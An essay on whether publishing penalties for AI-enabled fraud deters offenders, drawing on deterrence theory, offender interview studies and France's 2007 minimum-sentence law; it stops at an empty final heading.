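# Does publishing the penalties for AI misuse deter misusers who rarely know the sentence they face?

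## What a published penalty has to do in order to deter

AI misuse is the intentional use of an AI system by a person to do something harmful and prohibited, such as fraud. Lawmakers and prosecutors respond with criminal penalties, and AI companies respond with account bans. They announce these consequences partly to deter people, meaning to make them refrain from an offence for fear of punishment. The practice assumes that potential offenders will hear the announcement and weigh it. Criminologists have long doubted this, because offenders in most surveys know little about sentences.

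Consider a man who is thinking about a voice-cloning fraud. He has a recording of a stranger's voice from social media, software that can imitate it, and the phone number of the stranger's grandmother. He plans to ring her in her grandson's voice and beg for bail money. Suppose that the legislature has just lengthened the sentence for fraud committed with AI, as American lawmakers have proposed, and that a minister has announced the change on television. For the announcement to stop the call, all of the following must happen:

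1. The state publishes the penalty.
2. The news reaches this man.
3. He understands it, sees that it covers what he is planning, and believes it.
4. It comes to mind while he is deciding whether to ring.
5. It outweighs the money he expects to make.

A published penalty deters a would-be caller only if every step after publication succeeds. If six in ten of those who reached each step got through it, only about 13 in 100 would get through all four.

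The philosopher Jeremy Bentham described much of this chain in the eighteenth century. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that a punishment can affect people only while they have it in mind, and that "to be remembered it must have been learnt". He listed cases in which punishment must fail, including when nobody has brought the penalty to the offender's notice, when the offender is too drunk to be deterred by a penalty he knows, and when he does not realise that the law covers what he is about to do.

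In *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (2004), the law professor Paul Robinson concluded that how lawmakers formulate criminal rules deters only in the unusual situations where the preconditions for deterrence exist, and that even there the effects are minor and unpredictable. He acknowledged that some educated people, including white-collar offenders, are "keeping up with what the rules are", according to Penn Today's *Do stiffer rules deter criminals?* (2004). Some voice-cloning fraudsters may well belong in that group. But Robinson argued that even people in this group tend not to be deterred, because they discount future consequences and rarely expect the police to catch them.

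### Knowing the law, and hearing about it

A person who "knows the law" may know any of four things:

- that the act is illegal
- that someone enforces the law
- roughly how severe the punishment is
- the exact penalty

A man who uses a cloned voice to trick a grandmother out of her savings surely knows that he is committing a crime. He may not know whether any police force pursues such calls, especially if he rings from another country. He probably assumes that fraudsters go to prison for a while, but he almost certainly doesn't know that using AI adds, say, two years. Yet a new sentencing enhancement (a rule that raises the sentence when the offence has a stated feature, such as the use of AI) changes only the length of the sentence. Where the conduct was lawful until recently, the news that it is now a crime could matter more than how long the sentence is.

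Publishing a penalty could also reduce misuse without frightening anyone. Williams and Hawkins (1986), in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, reviewed studies of how people perceive the risk of punishment. They distinguished deterrence from cases where a penalty strengthens someone's own condemnation of an act, so that he refrains on moral grounds. The criminologist Jack Gibbs called this "normative validation", and it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the sentence. A fall in offending after a well-publicised law could come from either deterrence or normative validation.

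It also matters whether the authorities published the penalty, delivered it or raised it. Publishing a penalty makes it available to anyone who looks. Delivering it means telling a particular person about it, through a letter, a conversation with a police officer or a warning on the screen where he uploads the recording. Raising it changes the punishment, whether or not anyone hears about the change. A new statute usually raises a penalty and publishes it, but delivers it to nobody. *The Rationale of Punishment* already had a separate entry for a penalty that the state has promulgated but not made known to the individual, which Bentham thought could happen with any written statute.

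Fraud already carries a prison sentence, so a longer one can only add marginal deterrence, meaning the offences it prevents beyond those the existing sentence already prevents. If a study finds that offending didn't change after a penalty rose, the reason may be that the extra years frighten nobody or that nobody heard about them.

### The expected cost of an offence

Theories of deterrence describe a punishment by its certainty, severity and swiftness. Certainty is the probability that the authorities detect and punish the offence, severity is the size of the punishment, and swiftness is how soon it follows the offence. Potential offenders respond to the perceived sanction, which is the certainty and severity they expect, whether or not they are right.

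The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned certainty and severity into a calculation. On his account a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way. Becker wrote that expected utility as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, Y is the income from the offence (psychic as well as monetary), and U translates income into satisfaction. If every extra unit of income is worth as much to him as the last, the formula shrinks to Y − pf, and the threat comes down to a single product:

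expected cost = believed chance of punishment × believed sentence

The word "believed" is consistent with Becker, who expressly did not assume perfect knowledge. But Williams and Hawkins complained that economists who tested the theory used objective measures of punishment in place of what people believed, and so did not test whether real penalties shaped perceived ones.

Here are some invented numbers for the man with the cloned voice, with the cost in days of prison.

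| Believed chance | Believed sentence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 year | about 7 days |
| 2% | 5 years | about 37 days |
| 20% | 1 year | 73 days |
| 2% | 10 years | 73 days |

Suppose a misuser believes the sentence is one year when it is really five, and puts his chance of being punished at about 2%. If publicity corrects his belief about the sentence, his expected punishment rises from about 7 days in prison to 37. If he still believes the sentence is one year but comes to think the chance of punishment is 20%, it rises to 73 days, about twice as much. Learning the true sentence is enough to deter him if the money is worth 20 days in prison to him, but if it is worth 100 days, none of the expected punishments in the table would deter him.

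In the simple version of the model, certainty and severity are interchangeable. The table raises the chance of punishment tenfold and the sentence only fivefold, but multiplying the sentence by ten instead would give the same 73 days. The table therefore doesn't show that certainty matters more than severity, though readers often take that lesson from sums like these. This interchangeability is why harsher penalties are so tempting to governments. Detection needs police, judges and juries, while a longer sentence looks nearly free, at least on the day the legislature votes for it. Becker saw this as a promising explanation for why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries commonly caught few offenders but punished those they convicted very harshly. Bentham had similarly recommended that legislators increase the size of a punishment to make up for any shortfall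 in its certainty or nearness.

The last row of the table shows that publicity can weaken deterrence. If the man believes the sentence is ten years, learning that it is five halves his expected punishment, from 73 days to 37. If half of all potential fraudsters believe the sentence is one year and the other half believe it is ten, telling everybody the truth adds 29 days for the first half and removes 37 for the rest, so the average threat gets slightly weaker.

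*Of Crimes and Punishments*, Cesare Beccaria's 1764 book that began the modern literature on deterrence, argued that crime falls as more people read and understand the laws, because "the ignorance and uncertainty of punishments" makes people more likely to give in to their passions. Beccaria was attacking legal codes written in a language that ordinary people could not read, and he was surely right about those codes. But his argument applies to sentences only if people who don't know them mostly guess too low, and he didn't consider that they might guess too high.

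In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham distinguishes the real value of a punishment, which the offender discovers by suffering it, from its apparent value, which is how severe it seems beforehand. Only the apparent value influences conduct, so the benefit comes from it, while the real punishment is the harm done to get that benefit. If hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as much, Bentham wrote, it would be folly or cruelty to hang anyone in person. He wanted the announcement of a penalty to list every hardship it involves, because a hardship people don't know about cannot influence them. But he also preferred, as a maxim, a punishment that looks more severe than it is to one that looks less severe.

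Governments follow this maxim, perhaps without meaning to, whenever they advertise the statutory maximum, the longest sentence the law allows. Courts usually impose far less, so a reader who takes the maximum for the usual sentence will overestimate the threat. A leaflet that gave typical sentences would lower his estimate and so weaken deterrence. But a reader who has seen a friend get probation may stop believing the official figure altogether.

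### What the multiplication leaves out

If deterrence depends on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, a guaranteed week in jail is about as frightening as a 2% chance of a year in prison. But Beccaria wrote that a small, certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a harsher one that leaves some hope of escape. He also thought people get used to severity, so that in time being broken on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. Becker's fuller formula can accommodate Beccaria's point about certainty, but offenders would have to like risk to respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the sentence.

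One more ordinary explanation is impatience. The fifth year of a sentence is far off, and a man who needs money this week may barely count it. If each year in prison counts half as much to him as the year before (a steep rate, for illustration), a five-year sentence counts as less than two years. Correcting his belief from one year to five then raises the expected penalty, as he weighs it, from 7 days to about 14, instead of 37. A one-year sentence still counts in full, and so does any rise in the chance of serving it.

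People also tend to think they are less likely to be caught than others are. Robinson described offenders who explain that Joe got caught because Joe is stupid. For someone who puts his own chance of being caught at one in a thousand, a five-year sentence amounts to an expected punishment of less than two days, and publicizing the sentence doesn't change his estimate of that chance. Some researchers suspect that severity doesn't matter unless punishment is certain enough. The idea is plausible, but the early surveys that Williams and Hawkins reviewed mostly failed to support it. One found that severity mattered more to people who thought punishment was likely, but most of the others found the opposite.

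The sentence is only part of what an offender stands to lose. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that arrest alone can damage a person's standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the court decides. He also breaks the certainty of punishment into stages. Suppose the police identify one voice-cloning fraudster in ten, courts convict half of those, and four in ten of the convicted go to prison. A fraudster then has a 10% chance of exposure but only a 2% chance of prison. If exposure is as bad for him as 100 days in prison, it adds 10 days to his expected penalty, more than the 7 days that a one-year sentence adds. Sentencing enhancements don't change that part of the threat. For reasons like these, Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension deters, rather than the certainty of punishment as a whole. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the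 US Justice Department, made this the first item in its *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016).

The formula also has no term for whether the penalty comes to mind at all. Beccaria favored swift punishment because he thought it would bring the penalty to mind. If punishment follows quickly, he argued, people associate it with the crime, so imagining the gain reminds them of the penalty. Delay weakens that association. Researchers have studied swiftness little since, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin adds that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since a person facing prison might sensibly want to get it over with.

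Perceived penalties affect behaviour less than early research suggested. The first surveys found that people who thought punishment likely reported fewer offences, but these surveys asked about present beliefs and past crimes. People who have offended and got away with it have learnt that the risk is low, which produces the same correlation without any deterrence. Williams and Hawkins report that the effect was usually much smaller when researchers measured beliefs first and offences later. Tyler's review (2024) ranks likelihood first among the properties of punishment, speed second and severity last, and describes deterrent effects as real but typically weak. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about five percent of the variation.

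The studies of actual sentences that Nagin finds most convincing support the same conclusion. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got many people to pay their overdue court-ordered fines. In California, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but it took an enormous penalty to produce that effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Nagin takes these results to mean that extra time deters when sentences are short and adds little or no deterrence when they are already long.

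One of his examples is a study by Randi Hjalmarsson that measured belief and behaviour separately. She used a national survey to see whether American boys noticed when they reached the age of majority and became liable to adult punishment. Their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

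## What offenders know about sentences, and what they think about when planning

In 1974 and 1975, interviewers visited 2,400 homes in Tucson, Arizona, and asked adults for the longest prison sentence the law allowed for various crimes. The survey covered 19 crimes, but each person answered questions about only four, giving around 500 answers per crime. Williams and Erickson (1981), in *Potential for Crime and Knowledge of Legal Sanctions*, found that the accuracy of the answers mostly didn't vary with sex, age or education. All of these groups knew similarly little about the penalties, including men and young people, who commit far more crime than women and older people do.

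Still, residents who wanted a long sentence for a crime tended to believe that the law already provided one. Williams and Erickson concluded that people think serious crimes ought to carry severe punishments and assume that the criminal code provides them. Williams and Gibbs (1981) found in *Deterrence and Knowledge of Statutory Penalties*, which used the same survey, that the maximum sentences people believed in rose with the real ones but didn't match them. That makes sense if residents and legislators both start from how bad a crime seems. Someone who has never read a statute can still work out that robbery carries a longer sentence than shoplifting.

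People also seem to guess at what counts as a crime. Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith, in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, questioned 203 residents of Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota, each of which had adopted an unusual rule on some point of criminal law. Residents of a state with an unusual rule described its law no differently from people elsewhere, and their answers followed their own views of what the law should be.

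If a scammer who clones a voice to rob a grandmother has ever thought about his sentence, he has probably guessed it from how wicked the crime seems. A legislature that adds two years for using AI doesn't change that guess. Press coverage that made AI fraud seem especially vile might raise it, even if no story mentioned the sentence.

The Tucson survey was a hard test, because a burglar who knew the usual local sentence for burglary but not the maximum would have failed it. The survey is also half a century old and covers one city. But a California Assembly committee reached a similar view in 1968 about an actual change in the law. It reported that the legislature had raised penalties for violent crime in response to public demand, and that the public didn't know about the increase.

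### Do beliefs follow real punishments?

A fairer test compares people's beliefs about punishment with the punishments courts impose. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties and asked about punishment in their own county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They compared the answers with data on actual punishment in each county. If punishment deters in the way legislators hope, residents of harsher counties should have believed that punishment was more likely, longer or quicker.

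Kleck and colleagues used five measures of punishment, which gave 20 estimates across the four crimes. Two showed beliefs rising with real punishment, one showed them falling, and the other 17 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests produce about one significant result by chance, so two in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction are weak evidence that beliefs track real punishment. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which summarised the study, criminals and non-criminals didn't differ significantly in the risks they perceived, even though criminals have more reason to learn about them.

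*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) tested whether people who are bad with numbers can still rank punishments correctly. A resident could wildly overstate every risk, for example, and still know that the police solve more murders than burglaries. But the order in which 1,500 respondents in 54 counties ranked punishments didn't match the true order either, whether for certainty, severity or speed.

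The criminologist Robert Apel, who has reviewed this research more than once, reaches a less bleak conclusion. In his chapter *Deterrence Perceptions* (2021), he writes that the average citizen knows reasonably well which penalties the law allows, but estimates their probability and size poorly. This and the Tucson finding can both be true, because someone can know that burglary can lead to prison without knowing the maximum sentence.

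Apel also found that beliefs come closer to reality in studies of common offences, such as drinking and marijuana use, among young people and offenders. Apel's later review, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (2022), adds that people notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that matters to them personally. The American boys who raised their estimate of the chance of jail when they came of age fit this pattern. Kleck and colleagues, by contrast, asked about crimes such as homicide, which hardly any of their respondents will ever consider committing. Someone who regularly commits fraud may well know more about how the police treat fraud than a random resident of Chicago knows about how courts treat murder. That is the best reason not to apply the county results directly to AI misuse.

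### Fear without accurate knowledge

Fear of prison can deter people even when their beliefs about sentences don't correlate with the actual sentences. Suppose everyone in all 54 counties believes a burglar has a one in three chance of spending five years in prison. If some counties are much harsher than others, there is no correlation between belief and reality, yet the belief could be preventing thousands of burglaries. The missing correlation does suggest that a county that quietly doubles its sentences gets no extra deterrence, because nobody notices.

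Nagin argued in 1998 that even if beliefs about punishment affect crime, policy can deter crime only if it can change those beliefs. Pickett and Roche quote this argument in *Arrested Development* (2016) and add that several studies had looked for a link between real and perceived risk, but none had found one. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, repeats Williams and Hawkins's complaint that economists take for granted that potential offenders know the real punishment levels.

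Economists can reasonably reply that if crime falls when the real risk of arrest rises, some people must be noticing the change. Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021), in *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, note that research consistently finds that objective conditions related to the risk of arrest affect crime, although researchers have usually assumed, rather than tested, that perceptions explain the effect. Durlauf and Nagin reviewed research on imprisonment and deterrence and found overwhelming evidence of substantial deterrent effects in a range of settings, but little evidence that increases in severity have strong effects.

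A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that people notice what is in front of them. A burglar can see a patrol car but not the average sentence in his county. Because nobody announces that average, Kleck and colleagues didn't test what happens when a government advertises a harsher sentence, as France did in 2007.

### Knowing the penalty and thinking about it

Even if publicity teaches a scammer who uses a cloned voice exactly what sentence he is likely to face, he may not think about it when he makes the call. Publicity can inform people who don't know the penalty, but it does little to deter those who know it and disregard it, as many smokers disregard the risk of lung cancer.

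Interview studies often lump the two problems together. The economist David Anderson (2002), in *The Deterrence Hypothesis and Picking Pockets at the Pickpocket's Hanging*, reported that 76% of offenders either perceived no risk of arrest or had no idea of the likely punishment. He describes the study in a textbook chapter, *Do Potential Criminals Contemplate Their Fates*. His team interviewed 278 male inmates in two state prisons and a county jail. Of these men, 63% either hadn't expected to get caught or hadn't thought about it, and 53% either hadn't known the punishment or hadn't thought about it. Together with the combined figure of 76%, these totals imply the following breakdown:

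| | Knew the punishment and thought about it | Didn't know it, or didn't think about it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they might get caught | 24% | 13% |
| Didn't expect to get caught, or didn't think about it | 23% | 40% |

News about the sentence was most likely to deter the 13% who thought they might get caught but had no punishment in mind, though even some of these men may have known the punishment and not thought about it. The 40% had no punishment in mind either, but they never expected to serve a sentence, so learning what it was would have given them less reason to stop. Another 24% of the inmates thought they might get caught, knew the punishment, considered it and committed the crime anyway.

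Anderson is more hopeful about publicity. He suggests a campaign to advertise specific penalties to people who don't know them. For people who feel invincible, he proposes a billboard reading "There are a million people in prison who didn't think they'd be caught", which his own figures support better than the penalty campaign.

Tunnell (1988), in *Doing Crime*, had repeat offenders describe particular decisions in their own words, which makes it easier to tell ignorance from inattention. The 60 men were in prison in Tennessee, mostly for burglary and robbery, and nearly all had been there before. All said they had known their actions were illegal, but many learnt how severe the punishment was only after their arrest. Some burglars thought burglary carried three years when it carried ten. One armed robber assumed that a first conviction would bring probation, and got five years. Another man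 hadn't heard of Tennessee's "Class X" penalty, though by the time of the interview he knew that it was "supposed to be a deterrent". These men had guessed too low, so accurate publicity would at least have raised their estimates of the penalty.

Most of the men weren't thinking about prison anyway. *The Socially Bounded Decision Making of Persistent Property Offenders* (Shover and Honaker, 1991) draws on interviews with the same group after their release. Of the 34 whose accounts covered the question, 21 had given no thought to the possibility of arrest. The other 13 had thought about it but easily put it aside. One man said, "you think about going to prison about like you think about dying". Shover and Honaker compare thieves to bricklayers, who don't dwell on what a collapsing scaffold would do to them.

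Shover and Honaker report that other researchers got similar answers elsewhere. Among 83 imprisoned burglars, 49% hadn't thought about the chances of getting caught for any particular offence in their last period of offending. Most of the rest saw little or no chance of getting caught. Among 113 men convicted of robbery or a related offence, more than 60% hadn't thought about getting caught, and another 17% had thought about it but hadn't considered it a problem.

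All these figures depend on memory. The Tennessee men described crimes committed one to 15 years earlier, and each chose one he remembered well. A man in prison may also find it easier to say he never thought about the risk than to admit that he thought about it and got it wrong.

### Why offenders leave the penalty out

The most common explanation is that offenders expect to get away with it. Tunnell's article *Choosing Crime* (1990) reports that the Tennessee men believed they wouldn't get caught, that a prison term would be fairly short if they did, and that prison wasn't very threatening. Some of this came from experience. Apel found that people revise their beliefs about risk according to what happens to them and to others, so an offender who has got away with ten burglaries has reason to expect to get away with the next.

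An offender who never expects to serve a sentence has little reason to find out how long it is. His ignorance may therefore come from his confidence, and if so, telling him the penalty won't stop him.

Men who had already served time also knew how much an official sentence could be reduced. One of the Tennessee men dismissed an 18-month sentence as nothing, since good behaviour had cut it to about 13 months. When a long sentence is announced, someone like him can estimate how much less time he would serve.

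Most of the men also wanted money quickly, and 43 of the 60 said they hadn't considered any alternative to the crime they committed. Shover and Honaker describe what they call "life as party", in which men spend the proceeds on drink, drugs and good times and soon need more. One burglar told Tunnell that he blocked out the consequences because he had to have the money, and worried about them afterwards.

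Many of the Tennessee men drank or smoked to steady their nerves after they had roughly decided on the crime. One said he needed something to stop him shaking. He was clearly afraid, though a robber may fear being shot more than being sentenced. Others deliberately avoided thinking about arrest, partly because they believed that worrying would lead to mistakes. So when these men say they didn't think about prison, some of them mean that they made an effort not to. A longer sentence would probably do little to deter those men, because they could ignore the prospect of seven years in prison the same way they ignore five.

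Some things did frighten the men. When Tunnell asked them about a time they had decided against a crime, every one of them first described being put off by a police officer or a possible witness. When he asked for other reasons, they described a bad feeling about the place or the plan. One man reckoned that such feelings accounted for 75% of the crimes he had abandoned, and the thought of prison for 20 to 25%.

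Burglars who are not in prison behave in much the same way. For *Burglars on the Job*, Wright and Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis, which avoided relying on people who had just been caught. *Searching a Dwelling* (Wright, 2001) describes what these burglars did once inside a house. Most first made sure that nobody was home, some by running through every room and others by standing still and listening. Then they searched quickly, usually starting with the main bedroom. They cared about getting caught, but the danger they had in mind was someone coming through the door in the next few minutes.

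Decker, Wright and Logie, in *Perceptual deterrence among active residential burglars*, came close to testing how offenders respond when they are made to consider the penalty. They described hypothetical burglaries to 48 active burglars and a matched group of non-offenders, varying the chance of arrest, the penalty and the likely haul. The penalty on its own didn't significantly affect either group's decisions. But the burglars were less willing to offend when a severe penalty came with a high risk of arrest.

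That fits Becker's multiplication, though it goes against most of the early surveys that Williams and Hawkins reviewed. The burglars were only answering questions, and 48 is a small sample. But even though the experiment avoided the difficulties of reaching people and holding their attention, severity alone had no detectable effect.

### Are burglars a good guide to fraudsters?

The offender samples can't show how many people the threat of prison stops, because someone who considers burgling a house but decides against it after remembering the sentence doesn't end up in a study of burglars. Tunnell accepts in *Choosing Crime* that harsher penalties may deter people who offend rarely or never, and doubts only that they deter frequent offenders. Many of the people lawmakers hope to deter from AI misuse may be beginners with a new tool and no criminal record, and the Tennessee interviews provide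 little evidence about them.

The studies also contain very little fraud. Shover and Honaker analysed 40 crimes, of which 27 were burglaries or armed robberies and one was a series of cheque forgeries. A voice-cloning fraud takes more preparation than most of these. The caller has to find a voice recording, a victim and a phone number, and he can stop at any point without anyone chasing him. He doesn't need to get drunk beforehand, and he has time to look up the sentence and worry about it.

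Anderson's figures offer some support for the idea that such offenders think harder about punishment. In the group that included forgers, 89% had thought about the punishment they might receive, compared with 45% of murderers. Depending on the offence, 21% to 47% of non-violent offenders knew exactly what their punishment would be, compared with 4% to 16% of violent offenders. But Anderson grouped the forgers with men who had escaped, broken parole or failed to pay child support. Anyone who escapes from prison has already heard a judge explain his sentence, so we may learn very little about forgers from the 89%.

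Identity thieves are a closer match. Heith Copes and Lynne Vieraitis interviewed 59 of them in American federal prisons. About a third had used their jobs to carry out the crime, for instance at mortgage companies and state motor vehicle departments, and many bought personal details from employees of businesses and government agencies. Such methods take planning, yet most of the thieves had given little thought to getting caught, and those who had thought about it considered the risk low. It seems that a person can plan a fraud carefully without considering the punishment.

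The sample is biased, however, because everyone in it had been caught. Copes and Vieraitis explain in *Assessing Identity Theft Offenders' Strategies and Perceptions of Risk* that they searched newspapers, legal documents and prosecutors' websites for people charged with or sentenced for identity theft, then checked which of them were in federal prison. Thieves who thought hard about arrest may have avoided it, or may have given up identity theft.

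Researchers have asked far fewer fraudsters and hackers than burglars what sentence they expected, so the case for treating these groups alike rests mostly on the identity thieves. Fraudsters may differ from burglars in either direction. A fraudster has more time to consider the penalty, but when he works by phone he doesn't see the cues that made the Tennessee men turn back, such as a passing police officer or a neighbour looking out of the window. If he makes 50 calls and nothing bad happens, he will probably conclude that nothing will. For some AI misuse, such as teenagers making sexual deepfakes of classmates, offenders may not know whether the act is a crime.

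## France, 2007: a harsher law was publicised and repeat offenders did not react

Nicolas Sarkozy campaigned for the French presidency in 2007 on a promise of minimum sentences for repeat offenders. He won in May, parliament passed the law in July, and it covered offences committed from 11 August onwards. The economist Arnaud Philippe studied the law's effects in *Learning by offending* (2024). Sarkozy's government publicised the change heavily, so Philippe's study is probably the closest existing test of whether publicising a penalty deters people.

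The law tied each minimum sentence to the statutory maximum for the offence. An offence with a three-year maximum now carried a one-year minimum, and one with a ten-year maximum carried a four-year minimum. Judges could go lower if they justified it in the verdict. Probation and suspended sentences counted toward the minimum, so three months in prison plus nine months suspended with probation satisfied a one-year minimum (Ouss and Philippe, 2024, *Are mandatory minimum sentences an effective tool to prevent recidivism?*).

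The minimums applied only to recidivists, whom French law defines as people who repeat the same type of offence, usually within five years. All property offences, including fraud, count as one type, so a man who commits fraud three years after a conviction for shoplifting is a recidivist. He would not be one if his second offence were drug possession. In 2006, 39% of the people whom French courts convicted already had a conviction, but only 7.5% were recidivists in the legal sense.

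News coverage rarely explained this to the public. Between June and September 2007, *Le Monde* published 37 articles about the law, of which two clearly explained the distinction. So did two of 45 articles in *Le Parisien* and two of 13 evening news reports on the two main television channels. The justice minister, Rachida Dati, gave interviews to all four outlets and never mentioned it. CRIN's *FRANCE* (2007), a news report on a children's rights website, stated that a repeat offender would spend at least a year in prison for a crime with a three-year maximum. This was wrong about both who would get the minimum and how much of it they had to spend in prison.

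People did hear that something had changed. Philippe (2015) notes in an earlier paper, *How far do criminals understand the criminal law?*, that Google searches for "peine plancher" (minimum sentence) rose from almost nothing before August to a peak in September.

The gap between the real law and the advertised one allowed Philippe to see who had understood it. Someone who believed the television version would think that any new offence now carried a minimum sentence. Someone who knew the actual rule would worry only about repeating an old type of offence. So the pattern of reoffending should depend on what people with a criminal record had made of the news:

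| What they made of the news | Same type of offence | New type of offence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it or ignored it | No change | No change |
| Believed the television version | Falls | Falls |
| Understood the rule | Falls | No change |

### Offending in the months after the law began

Courts imposed the longer sentences. In *Learning by doing*, a draft of the study, Philippe reports that average prison time for the targeted recidivists rose from 160 days to 267, an increase of 67%. Kilfoyle's *Research Q&A*, an interview with Philippe about the final version, puts the increase at 54%. Sentences for people with no record, or with a record for something else, changed much less. This made the law a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one.

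Philippe counted monthly offences in each of 177 courts and compared the change among recidivists with that among first-time offenders, a method called difference-in-differences. Before the law took effect, the average court convicted recidivists of about 8.5 offences a month. Afterwards, that number changed by less than 0.1 relative to first-time offenders.

This comparison has a margin of error of a little over two offences a month in either direction, so it could have missed a fall of about a quarter. A second test, in the appendix to *Learning by Offending*, is much more precise. Philippe took about 116,000 convictions from the year before the law and checked whether the offenders became less likely to reoffend once it was in force. Their rate of repeating the same type of offence fell by about 2.5%, and their rate of committing new types fell by 2%. Neither change is distinguishable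 from zero, and a fall of more than about 8% is unlikely.

In his own 2015 paper, however, Philippe found that both kinds of reoffending fell by roughly 3% to 9% in the first four months, as one would expect if people believed the television version. After that, only offences of the same type stayed lower. None of the people in that analysis had been to court under the new law, so if the result is right, they learned of the rule in some other way within months.

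The published version is more convincing than the 2015 analysis, which included driving offences. These made up 38% of its trials, and the law hardly affected them. Philippe also warned at the time that the short-term falls might partly reflect other changes that autumn. He later ran a similar test on people who hadn't gone to prison, the group he had used in 2015, and found no significant change in either kind of offence. Both papers are still compatible with a small, brief deterrent effect.

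Neither the complicated rule nor the sloppy coverage explains the null result well. The coverage made the law look broader than it was, so anyone who believed it had reason to avoid every kind of offence, and Philippe looked for that reaction. If distorted publicity frightens people more than accurate publicity does, France had the more frightening kind, and it still had little or no effect.

### People who heard a judge explain the law

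Philippe then studied people who had been tried under the new law. Suppose two men with earlier theft convictions each steal a phone, one on 5 August and the other on 15 August. Both are recidivists, but only the second faces the minimum sentence, and the judge has to refer to the new law when giving his verdict. Philippe followed people like these for four years after their release, or after the trial if they didn't go to prison. By then the same law applied to both men, so any difference in their behaviour would have to come from the earlier trial and sentence. He used people with a record for a different type of offence as a comparison group, to remove the effect of any general change around August 2007.

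The recidivists sentenced under the new law later committed fewer targeted offences, meaning offences for which they would face a minimum sentence again. Philippe estimates the fall at about 8% in the draft's summary and at 9% to 12% in its detailed results, depending on how many weeks around August he included. In the interview he gives it as 0.16 offences per person. On that figure, 100 such people committed about 119 targeted offences over four years instead of about 135. They committed as many other offences as before.

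Only the targeted kind of offending fell, which suggests that people learnt something from the harsher sentences. If they had offended less only because they came out of prison older or had lost touch with old friends, all kinds of offending should have fallen. They might still have learnt only to avoid whatever had just earned them a harsh sentence, so Philippe looked at people with several types of offence on their record. For example, a man with old convictions for theft and assault might get a minimum sentence for another theft. He will steal less if he has learnt only that theft is dangerous, but if he has understood the rule he will also avoid assault, because his old conviction makes him a recidivist there too. Reoffending fell by about 10% for both the type just punished and the older type, although the result for the older type is statistically weaker.

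Philippe also compared people who had more or less opportunity to hear the explanation:

| Group | Extra sentence? | Heard the judge? | Targeted offences | Other offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivists at their trial | Yes | Yes | Down 12% | No change |
| Recidivists who missed it | Yes | No | Down 12%, but very uncertain | Down 12%, uncertain |
| Co-defendants | No | Yes | Down | No clear change |
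| Former accomplices | No | No | No clear change | No clear change |
| Strangers in the same court session | No | Probably | No clear change | No clear change |

About a fifth of the offenders missed their trial, so they received the harsher sentences without hearing the judge's reasons. Their offending may well have fallen across all offences, but they didn't avoid the ones the law targeted in particular. They also differed from those who attended (for example, they were less often convicted of violence), so Philippe treats the comparison as suggestive.

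The co-defendants are better evidence that the explanation mattered. These were non-recidivists tried alongside a recidivist. Their sentences hardly changed, but they heard the judge apply the law to their partner, and afterwards they committed fewer offences of the types that would bring them under it. The draft estimates the fall at about 0.2 offences each. Co-defendants averaged only about 0.5 such offences over the four years, so the estimate is suspiciously large, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

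This knowledge doesn't seem to have spread to offenders' former accomplices. Philippe looked at about 20,000 people who had been convicted alongside someone in the main group in the previous five years. Many were probably still in touch, because his earlier research had found that offenders react when a former accomplice goes to prison. Yet they didn't change which offences they committed. They seem to have heard that their friend was in prison, but not about the rule that had lengthened his sentence. Philippe suggests this may be because people hide their crimes from one another and feel ashamed of their punishments.

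The strangers were first-time offenders tried for similar offences in the same court on the same day. French courts often read out all the verdicts at the end of a session, so many of these people were probably in the room for the explanation. They didn't react either, perhaps because they were waiting for their own verdicts and not listening closely.

### Ignorance or indifference?

The lack of reaction in the autumn of 2007 could mean that offenders hadn't heard about the law or that they had heard and didn't care. Philippe accepts that he cannot distinguish between these explanations using his data on those months. The behaviour of co-defendants suggests that ignorance was at least part of the reason, because they had served no extra time but responded once they knew about the law. Recidivists also responded once they knew, and they belonged to much the same population as the burglars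 who told Tunnell that they hardly thought about prison.

But a trial also shows people that the courts apply the law. The French had good reason to doubt this, because parliament had changed the penal code 30 times between 2002 and 2007, and some of the changes took effect years later or never. It was fairly sensible for a thief to ignore another announcement on the news, but much harder to ignore a judge giving his accomplice the minimum sentence. Philippe's results don't separate the effect of learning the rule from the effect of learning that judges enforce it, and a leaflet or a website might teach only the rule.

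The effect was also modest, since even people who had served the longer sentence and heard the explanation committed around nine in ten of the targeted offences they would otherwise have committed. The contrast with publicity is less clear than it looks, because the tighter test can't exclude a 7% fall among people who had only had the chance to see the news. It is fair to conclude that explanation in court worked better than television, but not that television had no effect.

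The reform was a very expensive way to teach people the law. Philippe estimates that the extra imprisonment cost about €10,000 per offender and prevented about 0.21 offences, including those by co-defendants, or nearly €48,000 for each offence prevented. If the explanation of the law was what deterred people, a probation officer could give it in a few minutes, and Philippe recommends trying this. He didn't test it, though, and the co-defendants are his only evidence that people respond to the explanation without serving the extra time.

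### How much this says about AI misuse

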